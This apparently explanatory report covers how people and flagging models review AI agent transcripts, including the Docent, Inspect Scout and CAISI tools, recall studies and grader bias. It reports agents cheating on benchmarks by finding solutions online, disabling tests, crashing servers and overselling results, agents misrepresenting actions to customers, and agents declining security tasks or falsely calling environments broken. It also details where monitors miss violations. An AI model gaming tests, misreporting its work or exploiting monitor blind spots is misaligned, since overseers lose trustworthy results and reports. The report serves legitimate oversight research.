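In a second experiment, students searched for a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment, in which one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, may explain this result. Students looked first at shapes that resembled that letter, but they did not inspect more of each display.

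Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets are a better use of people's time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on additional images that always contained a target. The second arrangement raised both detection and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from other shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiments were small and used simulated tumours and letters, but they give no reason to replace a second transcript reviewer with planted violations.

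### Applying the results to transcripts

The most transferable finding is that people can get worse at finding what a machine misses even when the team as a whole finds more. An organisation can check its own reviewers for this effect by planting violations that the flagging model does not flag. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the planted violations should include every important type, since practice on leaked customer data may not help reviewers notice a falsified test result.

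The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, people took between 13 and 23 seconds on average to decide that an image contained no target. Giving up early on a transcript can save hours rather than seconds, so reviewers may be more tempted to do it. Fatigue may also matter more. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position every 20 minutes, and CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites evidence that detection of artificial threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

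Violations also depend on context, while guns and tumours mostly do not. A gun in a bag is a threat whatever else the bag contains, but the email to the accountant in the invoice example was acceptable because the user had asked for it. To turn that email into a violation, an experimenter would have to remove the request and change any later message that referred to it. If the editing were poor, reviewers could learn to spot the edits instead of the violation. Airports have a similar problem even with single images. In one study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the artificial threats to look unrealistic.

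Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses without searching for them, because women develop symptoms and doctors diagnose the cancer. By contrast, if an agent pastes a customer's debts into a search engine and a reviewer misses it, nobody may ever report it.

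## Transcript-search tools from Transluce, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI

Unlike breast-screening software, which is built to look for cancer, a transcript-search tool has no fixed target. Its users have to describe the conduct that worries them, and the flagging model will probably overlook whatever the description leaves out.

Three organisations have published detailed accounts of how they use models to flag material in long AI transcripts for human review. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, makes a tool called Docent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source library. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, built a tool to look for cheating in its evaluations. Docent and CAISI's tool have uncovered serious faults in tests of AI agents, but there is little evidence on how much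 any of the three tools misses.

### From a worry to a rubric

A Docent search can start from a plain description, such as cases where an agent keeps calling a program that isn't installed. Transluce warns that such a description is rarely enough. People can recognise cheating more easily than they can define it, and language models apply loose definitions literally and inconsistently.

Docent therefore has a refinement agent, a language model that reads a sample of the transcripts and turns the description into a rubric, a written procedure for the flagging model to follow. The agent asks the user about unclear cases and revises the rubric in response. If the user has labelled some transcripts and the flagging model's verdicts differ from those labels, the agent proposes changes to fix the disagreements.

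The flagging model then applies the rubric to each transcript. According to Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the model returns "match" or "no match" with an explanation that cites and links to passages in the transcript. Docent can also cluster the matches so that the reviewer sees which problems are most common.

A finished rubric can be very specific. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes one for agents that oversell their success. The flagging model first collects every claim, such as "All builds and tests pass," that the agent made about what it had done, what worked or what it had checked, and leaves out plans, questions and admissions of uncertainty.

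Transluce applied this rubric, and another for agents that weaken monitoring without permission, to 8,600 real transcripts. The model flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce's own work. These flag rates can differ from the true prevalence. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions, false flags would make up more than half of the 1.8%. The 0.1% rate suggests that false flags are much rarer than that, at least in Transluce's own sessions.

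Transluce no longer recommends the refinement agent as the main way to use Docent. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the current version, in which a coding agent such as Claude Code writes a plan with two kinds of steps. Query steps select transcripts by recorded facts such as the model or the score. In reading steps, a language model answers a question about each selected transcript.

### Looking for cheating in SWE-rebench

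Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) demonstrates the method on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can resolve recent programming tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The user asks Claude Code to score the agents' runs for possible cheating.
2. Claude Code writes a short script. Its query step selects 200 runs that the benchmark recorded as successful, and its reading step contains a rubric for suspicious conduct.
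3. Docent displays the plan, including the full prompt, and waits for the user to approve it.
4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reads the 200 runs one at a time and scores each for cheating, citing the passages that support its claims.
5. The user opens the suspicious runs from a table of results and checks the cited passages.

Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The approval step lets users catch a badly chosen sample or a vague rubric before paying to have the transcripts read. Users can also skip this step, and the sample requests in Transluce's *Docent Agent* include an instruction for the agent to accept the plan automatically.

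The query step matters as much as the rubric because it excludes transcripts before any model reads them. Here it excluded every run in which an agent tried to cheat and failed. A sample of 200 is also small for finding rare behavior. If 0.3% of the successful runs involved cheating, a random sample of 200 would contain no examples about 55% of the time.

### A leak that Docent exposed

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used Docent on a much larger project. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, and Docent's flagging model read 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth.

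One of the benchmarks was TAU-bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Its official software included an agent that received a file of worked examples before each task. The Docent analysis showed that some of these examples came from the test. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results. Accuracy scores alone would not have exposed this fault in the benchmark's code.

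Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent's flags by reading samples of flagged transcripts for three rubrics. Precision was 0.87 (49 transcripts) and 0.94 (36 transcripts) for the two rubrics about whether agents had followed instructions, and 1.00 (31 transcripts) for the rubric used to find agents that had checked their own work. None of the three rubrics was about cheating.

The team did not measure recall, because misses were much harder to verify than false flags in such long, complex transcripts. Transluce's documentation explains how users can label transcripts to test a flagging model, but gives no recall figure for Docent.

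### Building a scanner for refusals

Scout's users build scanners, which are either keyword searches or flagging models given instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes how a team built a scanner to explain poor results on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent has to find a secret string.

The team put the transcripts in a database, removed incomplete runs and read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined an important step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The team had started by asking whether it could trust the results, and now asked more narrowly how often agents refused.

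A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. The team therefore prompted a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They tried the prompt on 10 transcripts, then on 10 more. The model sometimes started solving the security puzzle instead of judging the transcript, so they clarified its task in the prompt.

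To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts, and Scout compared the labels with the scanner's output. On 400 samples, the scanner achieved an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused, which means recall was at least 0.996. It also chose the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time.

While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some agents had abandoned the puzzle after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the software environment was broken, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. F1 measures only how well the scanner agrees with a person's labels, so the team could not have learned from the high score whether their definition was too narrow.

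Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. According to *Seven simple steps*, scanners do better with explicit signs of misconduct than with subtle ones, so the refusal scanner's recall can't be generalised to other Scout scanners. Mohl and colleagues tested Scout scanners that flag other problems against human graders.

The guide recommends that the people who label transcripts not see the scanner's verdicts, for the same reason that flags are withheld from a radiologist in second reading. If a scanner reports only what it detects, people should also label a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

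### Dividing long transcripts

Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. *Seven simple steps* therefore recommends splitting long transcripts into chunks, or giving the scanner only one type of message or a short period of activity. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, Scout can divide a transcript to fit a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Docent can select part of a transcript, such as the last five messages or the three on either side of an error. It keeps the original message numbers, so citations still lead to the right place in the full transcript.

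Splitting a transcript can separate an action from the message that explains it. Suppose a scanner reads the invoice agent's 212 messages in chunks of 50. The email to the accountant, at message 63, is in the second chunk, but the user's request for it, at message 4, is in the first. A model that reads each chunk separately will probably flag the email. It could also miss a violation that is apparent only when two distant messages are read together.

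A default setting can also hide evidence. When users write their own scanners, Scout's standard function for converting messages to text leaves out system messages, which contain a developer's standing instructions to the agent. If the company had put its rule about customer data there, the scanner would not receive the rule unless somebody changed the setting or repeated the rule in the scanner's prompt.

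*Seven simple steps* lists the effect of transcript length on scanners as an open question. Some tools try to give reviewers more context around each result. Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues built on top of Scout, produces a report of everything an agent did in a run, with links from the scanners' labels to the original messages.

### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Some of the cheating broke no written rule. For example, CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions online.

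CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what each flagging model received:

- a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything else;
- the transcript, including system messages, tool calls and tool results;
- the official score and the task's intended solution.

For each suspected case, the model returned a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Three models did this independently, and CAISI reported cases in which their average confidence was at least 5.

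Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can suppress a correct flag. If one model gives a confidence of 10 and the other two each give 2, the average is 4.7 and the case falls below the threshold. For rare and harmful violations, a company might prefer to have a person check any case that at least one model flags with high confidence.

While developing the rubric, CAISI deliberately used "overzealous" flagging models. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives two examples of this approach, flagging every internet search and flagging every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People reviewed the flags, narrowed the rubric and saved their labels for later tests. Disagreements between the models helped the reviewers find unclear rules.

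Giving the models the intended solutions made them much more reliable, especially on security puzzles, where the secret string can be hidden in many legitimate ways. There were also fewer false flags when CAISI rewrote its instructions to the agents. The old instructions for one benchmark banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. The new instructions allow downloading the source code but ban looking up detailed analyses or attack code.

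The search found successful cheating on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, on fixing real software bugs | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it passed the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, on exploiting known vulnerabilities | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

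In one CVE-Bench case, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept sending random data to a server until the server stopped responding. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All the models tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly.

People checked every successful case that CAISI reported, which is good evidence that these cases are real. CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed others, and Hamin and Edelman label the percentages as lower bounds. CAISI gives no estimate of recall, so the true rates could be slightly or much higher.

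### Where reviewers look and what they miss

| | Docent | Inspect Scout | CAISI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reviewer starts | Passages cited in the explanation | Messages cited in the explanation | Listed message numbers |
| What the flagging model may not read | Transcripts outside the query, messages outside the slice and most metadata | Messages that the user or a default setting filters out | Transcripts outside the chosen benchmarks |
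| Route to unexpected conduct | Open-ended questions and clustering | Manual reading and an "other" category | An "other" category and deliberately broad early searches |
| Recall reported by the makers | None in the documentation | At least 0.996, for refusals only | None |

All three tools process the transcript first and direct the reviewer to a few messages instead of all of it. Citations help the reviewer reject false flags quickly. According to *Seven simple steps*, scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, but do so less often when they are required to cite the relevant lines.

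Citations are less useful when a model works from another model's summaries. In Docent, a reading step can cite only the material it received directly, so citations in a report based on summaries may lead only to those summaries. The reviewer then has to trace the citations back to the transcripts.

None of the three tools would lead a reviewer to an unflagged violation such as the invoice agent's search at message 188.

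### Finding conduct nobody asked about

An "other" category lets a flagging model report a form of cheating that the rubric does not list. CAISI does not say whether any of its published cases first appeared in that category. Even with the category, a model looking for cheating is unlikely to mention other problems, such as an agent leaking a customer's address.

Docent users can ask broader questions, such as what mistakes appear across a set of transcripts. In one of Transluce's examples, a model writes one or two sentences about any mistakes in each of 100 transcripts, and another model sorts these summaries into five to ten groups. Reviewers might find a problem in these groups that nobody had thought to put in a rubric. But a brief summary can easily omit a single improper message in a long transcript, and reviewers may miss a violation that occurs only once if it is sorted into a larger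 group.

Users can also have a model compare the transcripts of two agents. Transluce advises treating the result only as a hypothesis, because a language model asked to find a difference is likely to report one even if it isn't real. Users can test the hypothesis by having a model assess each transcript separately and then comparing the results.

Open-ended searches have uncovered problems in both benchmarks and model behavior. When Transluce launched Docent, it reported that the tool had found software packages missing from InterCode, a benchmark used to assess hacking ability. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Docent also found a transcript in which GPT-4o, after repeated failures, began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts", which a rubric written in advance would be unlikely to cover.

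People can find new categories by reading transcripts, as the Cybench team did with refusals. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute read a selection of transcripts from every model they tested, across tasks of varying difficulty. Manual reading covers only a small share of the transcripts but does not depend on a model detecting that something is wrong.

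Outsiders can help too if they have access to the transcripts. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish the records that teams submit with their results. After someone discovered that agents could find future bug fixes in a project's stored history, other researchers used these records to check how much the loophole affected the published scores. CAISI then searched its own transcripts for the same behaviour and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes to the code, though never at the solution to the bug it was fixing.

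## Benchmark transcripts scanned by models and graded by people

Mohl and colleagues measured recall on real transcripts by having people grade both flagged and unflagged ones. They built their scanners in Inspect Scout to look for faults in benchmarks for AI agents. The rules apply to the benchmark, so a transcript can contain a violation even if the agent behaved well. For example, a task breaks the rules if it leaves the solution in a file the agent can open.

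The researchers took their rules from an existing checklist for agent benchmarks. They left out rules that a transcript is badly suited to checking, such as whether the benchmark comes with a program that can solve every task. They then built scanners for four flaws:

- access to the answer, where the agent can see information that lets it pass without doing the intended work;
- tool failure, where a tool, website or software package that the task needs does not work;
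- unclear answer format, where the task leaves out details such as units or precision, so the scoring program may reject a correct answer;
- guessable answers, where there are so few plausible answers that the agent could pass by guessing.

### A severity scale from 0 to 3

The scanners and five human graders scored transcripts on the same scale: 0 for no evidence of the flaw, 1 for ambiguous evidence, 2 for a clear flaw that doesn't appear to affect the result, and 3 for a flaw that changes whether the agent passes. For example, when the flaw is access to the answer, a transcript scores 2 if the agent reads forbidden solution code but still can't pass, and 3 if it passes because of what it read. Mohl and colleagues counted scores of 2 and 3 as violations.

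Many disagreements fell close to that cut-off. Graders usually gave ambiguous cases a 1, while the scanners often scored them higher, and a one-point difference was enough to produce a false flag. Reviewers who open only transcripts with a score of 2 or more can also miss ambiguous cases. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a web application with a secret key that it had apparently memorised in training. Both scanners and the human grader gave this a 1 because it was unclear whether using public knowledge was a violation.

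The scanners and graders also worked from slightly different rules. The team based the scanners' prompts on the graders' rubrics, then revised the prompts during development. The scanner for access to the answer had instructions to flag doubtful cases, and the guessing scanner used a threshold of a 10% chance of success, which was not in the graders' rubric. Some of the scanners' apparent mistakes may therefore be correct applications of a different rule.

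### Separate transcripts for development and testing

The team used a development set of transcripts to improve the prompts and a separate test set to measure the results. Otherwise, a scanner could score well because its prompt fitted the transcripts the team had studied. The test set covered five benchmarks, two of which also appeared in the development set but with different tasks.

Graders made 770 assessments for the development set without seeing the scanners' output, but they could search the web and use other AI tools. They found few clear violations, so the researchers planted some. In one version, the researchers put the correct solution in the agent's instructions, told the agent not to reveal it, and removed that message from what the scanner would read.

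Agents often ignored the solution the benchmark had leaked and did the task in good faith, sometimes failing. Their transcripts contained little sign of the leak. The scanners almost always caught cases in which the researchers had told the agent to announce that it knew the answer, but real agents are unlikely to be so open. The researchers used the planted violations only for development and left them out of the performance figures.

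They then froze the prompts and ran the scanners on the test set with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have successors. Graders made 742 assessments of the test transcripts, this time with the scanners' output shown to them.

### Reweighting the graded sample

Mohl and colleagues aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because a random sample would have contained few violations. This gave them more violations to study but also made flagged transcripts much more common in the sample than in the full set.

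A hypothetical scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and people grade 25 from each group:

| | All transcripts | Graded | Violations found | Weight of each graded transcript | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 950 | 25 | 1 | 38 | 38 |

In the sample, the scanner flagged 20 of the 21 violations, which looks like a recall of 95%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represents 38 in the full set, while each flagged one represents two. The correct weight is

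weight = transcripts in the group / transcripts graded from the group

With these weights, the scanner flagged an estimated 40 of 78 violations, so recall is 51%.

In the real data, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 violations that graders confirmed for unclear answer formats, or 70%. Reweighting lowered its recall to 25%, so each missed violation must have counted, on average, about seven times as much as each flagged one.

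Reweighting also makes the estimate sensitive to a few grades. In the hypothetical example, estimated recall would have been 100% if the graders had found no violations among the 25 unflagged transcripts, and 34% if they had found two.

### Recall for each flaw

The table gives the reweighted results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Flaw | Confirmed violations in sample | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 specificity | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 specificity |
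|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) | 0.84 (0.82–0.86) | 0.42 (0.33–0.53) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) |
| Guessable answer | 19 | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) | 0.44 (0.29–0.64) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |
| Tool failure | 10 | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) | 0.89 (0.88–0.90) | 0.17 (0.00–0.46) | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) |

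Neither model was better at detecting every kind of violation. GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the guessable answers but only a quarter of the unclear formats, for which Sonnet 4.6 had a higher estimated detection rate. An organisation that tested a scanner on one kind of violation would learn little about how well it detects another.

Sonnet 4.6 could hardly tell transcripts with tool failures from those without. GPT-5.4 had higher recall, but only 16% of its flags for tool failure were correct. Agents' commands routinely fail, and the scanner often lacked the information to judge whether the benchmark had caused a failure.

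### Why 100 confirmed violations are needed

The width of these intervals depends mainly on how many violations the graders confirmed, because clean transcripts provide no information about recall. In a simple random sample with *n* confirmed violations and a true recall of *r*, the approximate margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

If recall is 0.75, the margin of error is 27 percentage points with 10 confirmed violations, 19 points with 20, and 8.5 points with 100. Mohl and colleagues therefore aimed for about 100. To find 100, people would have to read around 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts if 10% contained violations, or 5,000 if 2% did. The team drew half the sample from flagged transcripts where possible, but still did not reach 100 for any flaw.

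Clearing a benchmark takes fewer transcripts, because the aim is only to rule out a high violation rate. If a share *p* of transcripts contain a violation and the grader's recall is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *p·r*)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues calculated that if a person with a recall of 0.8 finds no violations in about 75 transcripts, a violation rate of 5% or more is unlikely. For the same conclusion, a scanner with a recall of 0.5 would have to find none in about 120. They called 0.5 a conservative assumption, but several of their scanners had lower recall. GPT-5.4, with a recall of 0.25 for unclear formats, would have to find none in about 240.

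### Accepting either scanner's flag or requiring both

The researchers also combined the two models' scores in two ways. The lenient method takes the higher score, so a flag from either model is enough. The stricter method averages the scores and rounds down, so scores of 3 and 1 produce a flag but 3 and 0 do not. A confident flag from one model can therefore be lost, as it could under CAISI's averaging.

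The next table applies the study's results for one flaw, access to the answer, to an example set of 1,000 transcripts. In this set, 140 transcripts contain the flaw, which is close to the prevalence implied by the study's figures.

| | Recall | Specificity | Violations flagged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.70 | 0.84 | 98 | 138 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.42 | 0.95 | 59 | 43 |
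| Either model | 0.75 | 0.80 | 105 | 172 |
| Stricter combination | 0.39 | 0.96 | 55 | 34 |

The lenient method catches 50 more violations than the stricter one but also raises 138 more false flags. At five minutes each, checking the extra flags would take about 16 hours. That may be a good use of time for a benchmark that many laboratories rely on. Adding Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 is harder to justify here, because it catches only seven more violations and raises 34 more false flags.

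If the two models had missed violations independently, accepting either flag would have given a recall of about 0.83. The actual recall of 0.75 suggests that they tended to miss the same ones, although its confidence interval extends to 0.88. The second model helped more with unclear formats, where accepting either flag raised recall from 0.45 for the better model alone to 0.61.

A second model also adds more information than a second run of the first. In the development set, repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other much more than GPT-5.4 agreed with Sonnet 4.6. But two models can agree and still be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two models judged whether agents had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. People labelled some of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. The two models agreed on 23 of these runs, and the human label contradicted them on five of the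 23. The researchers had chosen difficult runs for people to label, so the models' overall error rate was probably lower.

### Flaws that unaided readers would probably miss

Mohl and colleagues judge that some of the flaws would have been difficult or impossible for their graders to find without help. They did not test this by having unaided graders search the same transcripts, but their examples make it plausible.

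In one SWE-bench Verified run, Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. It searched the project's stored history, found the developers' own fix and opened it at message 69. At message 86 it wrote the same fix, including the explanatory comment. A person skimming the transcript would see an agent investigate a bug and repair it. To recognise that the solution had leaked, they would have to notice one command among dozens and compare two pieces of code.

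CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, had a similar weakness. One task required the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The labels were in the plotting program's code, so GPT-5.4 read them there and never ran the programs. Other CORE-Bench answers were easy to guess, such as a p-value of "<0.05". The benchmark could also reject reasonable answers, such as "light blue" for a line when the expected answer was "blue". Mohl and colleagues believe they were the first to report the answer leaks and guessable answers in CORE-Bench.

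### False flags from missing context

CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled because setting them up is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting errors as tool failures, whereas Sonnet 4.6 recognised them as intended. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for access to the answer, because the agent's job is to break into a system and find information it isn't supposed to have.

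GPT-5.4 made a different mistake on Tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer. In one transcript, the simulated customer mentioned which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 compared this with the expected solution, concluded that the benchmark had leaked privileged information, and gave the transcript a 3. Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader gave it a 0. The development set contained no conversations of this kind.

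CAISI's flagging models became more reliable when they were given the intended solutions, but the Tau2-bench case suggests that a solution can mislead a scanner that has no explanation of how the benchmark works. A company that scans its own agents would similarly need to give the scanner the agents' permissions and normal duties as well as the rule.

### Were the graders independent?

The study treats the human grades as correct, but the test-set graders could see the scanners' scores and explanations. If a grader accepted a false flag, it counted as a success for the scanner. If a grader overlooked a violation because the scanner had found nothing, the scanner's miss went uncounted. The second error can greatly inflate estimated recall because unflagged transcripts carry so much weight. In the hypothetical example above, overlooking the single unflagged violation would raise estimated recall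 from 51% to 100%.

A comparison of the two sets gives some reason for concern. The study measures agreement between scanners and graders with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. This version weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 0 against a 1. Kappa was higher in the test set than in the development set for seven of the eight combinations of model and flaw, although scanners usually do somewhat worse on new transcripts than on those used to develop them. For GPT-5.4 on unclear formats, kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.74.

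The graders saw the scanners' output, which could explain the rise, but so could the different mix of benchmarks. Recall did not rise in the same way. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.53 to 0.70 for access to the answer, but only from 0.22 to 0.25 for unclear formats. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have missed violations because long transcripts are hard to read. Any violation that both the scanners and the graders missed would not appear in the results.

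Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how visible suggestions affect human labelling in a controlled experiment. They had 410 online workers label short quotations from community discussions by theme. In the main experiment, the quotations were about vaccination and health in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by a language model.

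| | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1, with the majority's labels as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its measured performance improved only because the people who supplied the ground truth had seen those labels. A majority vote did not solve the problem, since all five people had seen the same suggestions. Workers with suggestions were no faster, but they reported more confidence in their answers. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. People applied the label for basing vaccination decisions on data to 4 of 200 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them.

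The evidence is indirect, and the effect on Mohl and colleagues' graders may have been smaller. The themes were subjective, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. The graders of the benchmark transcripts knew the subject and discussed ambiguous cases. But they had to make difficult judgements, particularly about whether an answer format was clear enough.

People accept wrong suggestions on objective tasks too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the written rules to recognise. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have made without them. Participants with more favourable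 attitudes to AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure themselves. If review software demands a written reason for rejecting a flag but lets reviewers confirm one with a click, they could confirm more false flags.

### Grading without the model's labels

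Mohl and colleagues broadly followed *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, but they did not take its advice to hide the scanner's output from graders of the test set. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, did hide the models' labels in a study of AI agents working for a simulated bank. A program checked the agents' actions against the bank's rules in 3,120 short conversations. Two language models then judged whether the agents' messages to customers misrepresented their actions.

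To check those judgements, Huyut personally coded 50 conversations that at least one model had flagged and 50 that neither had. The coding sheet did not show the models' labels or which agent had produced the conversation. Huyut's codes agreed closely with those of both models on whether an agent had denied an action it had taken, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.92. Kappa was no higher than 0.09 on the vaguer question of whether the agent had otherwise misrepresented a request's status, so Huyut did not interpret those labels. Had Huyut seen the models' labels while coding, he or she might have adopted some of them and not discovered how unreliable they were.

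Some of the human codes were wrong even though the labels were hidden. Huyut later corrected nine of them because the coding sheet had left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run. Only one person did the coding, so the study can't show whether another person would have agreed. The kappas were calculated on a sample in which half the conversations had a flag, so they do not give the models' recall across all 3,120.

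A blind grader still needs to see everything the agent did. In 26% of the 287 conversations with a rule violation, both models flagged the agent for denying a forbidden action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a customer's loan after the deadline and then told the customer that cancellation was no longer possible. A grader who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal.

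An organisation with few enough transcripts can have people grade all of them instead of a sample. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Three people divided up all 396 runs and graded them without seeing an AI auditor's scores. If their grades are treated as correct, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 for deciding whether an agent had reproduced a claim. Because people graded every run, no reweighting was needed, but only one person graded each run.

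Graders who can't see the model's labels lose the help that may have exposed the Django leak. They can get it back by seeing the labels after recording their own, as in *WhoSaidIt*. An expert on that project later reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreements. A review limited to disagreements would miss every transcript that both the person and the model wrongly passed as clean.

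## Which violations go unflagged in an ordering assistant and two planted-error tests

A flagging model's recall shows how many violations it misses but not why, and the right fix depends on the reason. The fix is to provide more of the transcript if the model never received the evidence, or to improve the rubric if the model described the problem but had no category for it.

### A coffee-ordering agent and its release gate

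*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with people who read every transcript. The transcripts were simulated conversations, each with five to nine customer messages, with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, answers questions and fills a cart. It should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it.

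The judge, a language model, gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded check, so the judge's scores and notes did not affect the overall result.

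In one batch, the gate surfaced two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers identified, or 22%. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed. These counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22% runs from 6% to 55%.

The two results are also hard to reconcile. Judging by the conversation numbers, the second batch (166 to 265) includes the first (166 to 196), yet the gate failed no conversations in the second batch. The two captured problems may have come from a log of the judge's low scores rather than from the gate. The absence of gate failures is easier to interpret, because a gate that doesn't use quality scores will miss almost every quality problem, however good the judge is.

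### Notes filed under "brand voice"

Zhang and colleagues then examined the judge's comments on 220 conversations and found a bug note on 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the 125 notes led the gate to fail a conversation.

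Across all their batches, reviewers identified 30 recurring problems, half of which fell outside the rubric's three categories, such as keeping track of the cart or handling allergies. Misfiling can mislead even someone who reads the scores. A manager who sees many brand-voice failures might rewrite the agent's greetings and leave the confirmation step unchanged.

Connecting the notes to the gate, so that every conversation with a note fails, would probably block many good conversations. The researchers did not measure how many of the notes were right, but in a separate check, two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations, or 20%. The judge had left notes on 57% of its conversations. If the two sets are comparable, about two-thirds of the notes concerned conversations in which neither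 annotator would have found a defect. The annotators missed some real defects, so more of the notes may have been right than this comparison suggests.

### A flat white and a confirmation three messages later

In one test conversation, the customer asks for the total for a flat white. The customer then asks how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte. The fourth message is "ok cool, just confirm my order."

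Zhang and colleagues describe a recurring problem in which an ordering agent loses track of an order it proposed earlier, or changes the price without telling the customer. Suppose the agent quoted $5.50 three turns ago and should now place the order at that price, but it replies that the order is confirmed at $6.50. This reply is polite and does what the customer asked, and the original quote was also fine when the agent sent it. The violation is the mismatch between the two replies, so a flagging model that scores one reply at a time misses it.

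Another customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should warn the customer first depends on what is in the cart.

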